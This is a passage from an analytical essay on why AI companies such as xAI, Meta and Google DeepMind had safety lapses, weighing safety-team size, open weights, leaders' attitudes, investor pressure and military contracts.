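The size and age of the safety team matter most at xAI. The company was two years old and had few safety staff when it released Grok 4. A year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team". That fits the missing report, the weak filters and the old instructions that slipped back into Grok's prompt. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the top three companies might do better because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been at it the longest, but he declined to speculate.

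Age alone can't explain the lapses, since Meta's lab dates from 2013, long before Anthropic existed. Meta also had safety staff who warned about romantic chatbots and were overruled. The size of a safety team depends partly on what a company's leaders want, so it is hard to count as a separate cause.

Open weights may help explain only some of Meta's lapses, and none involving Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, which were not open-weight releases. A developer that releases its model's weights may feel that users are partly responsible for safety, and Meta's advice to Llama 4's users partly reflected that attitude.

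A leader's attitude best explains the chatbot rules and Grok's political instructions. It explains less about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Hassabis's lab released without a report only weeks after he had warned about racing. He may not have been closely involved, since two of Cai's sources say he handed much of Gemini's management to deputies soon after the project began in 2023.

### Would investors have been worse?

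The obvious objection to separating a lab from its parent company is that it would then depend on investors, who might be less patient. In the five years to 2024, DeepMind used more than $9.6 billion of Google's money for operating expenses, and all its revenue came from inside Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise that money elsewhere or sell products sooner. It might have published its safety reports on time, but it would have had less freedom to hold back a disappointing model.

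Employees of independent labs can also have a financial reason to move fast. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving partly to join AI companies before those companies went public, hoping to become very rich. People whose wealth depends on a successful share sale may not want to delay a launch.

However, a parent company also has investors. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, left to co-found a public benefit corporation and said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean has an obvious reason to speak well of the new arrangement. The new company is also not fully independent, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its computing.

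Military contracts are a rough test of which companies can turn down money. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. OpenAI and xAI made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon told the military to stop using its products. Whether or not those restrictions were right, Google could more easily have afforded to lose the business than Anthropic, which depends on investors.
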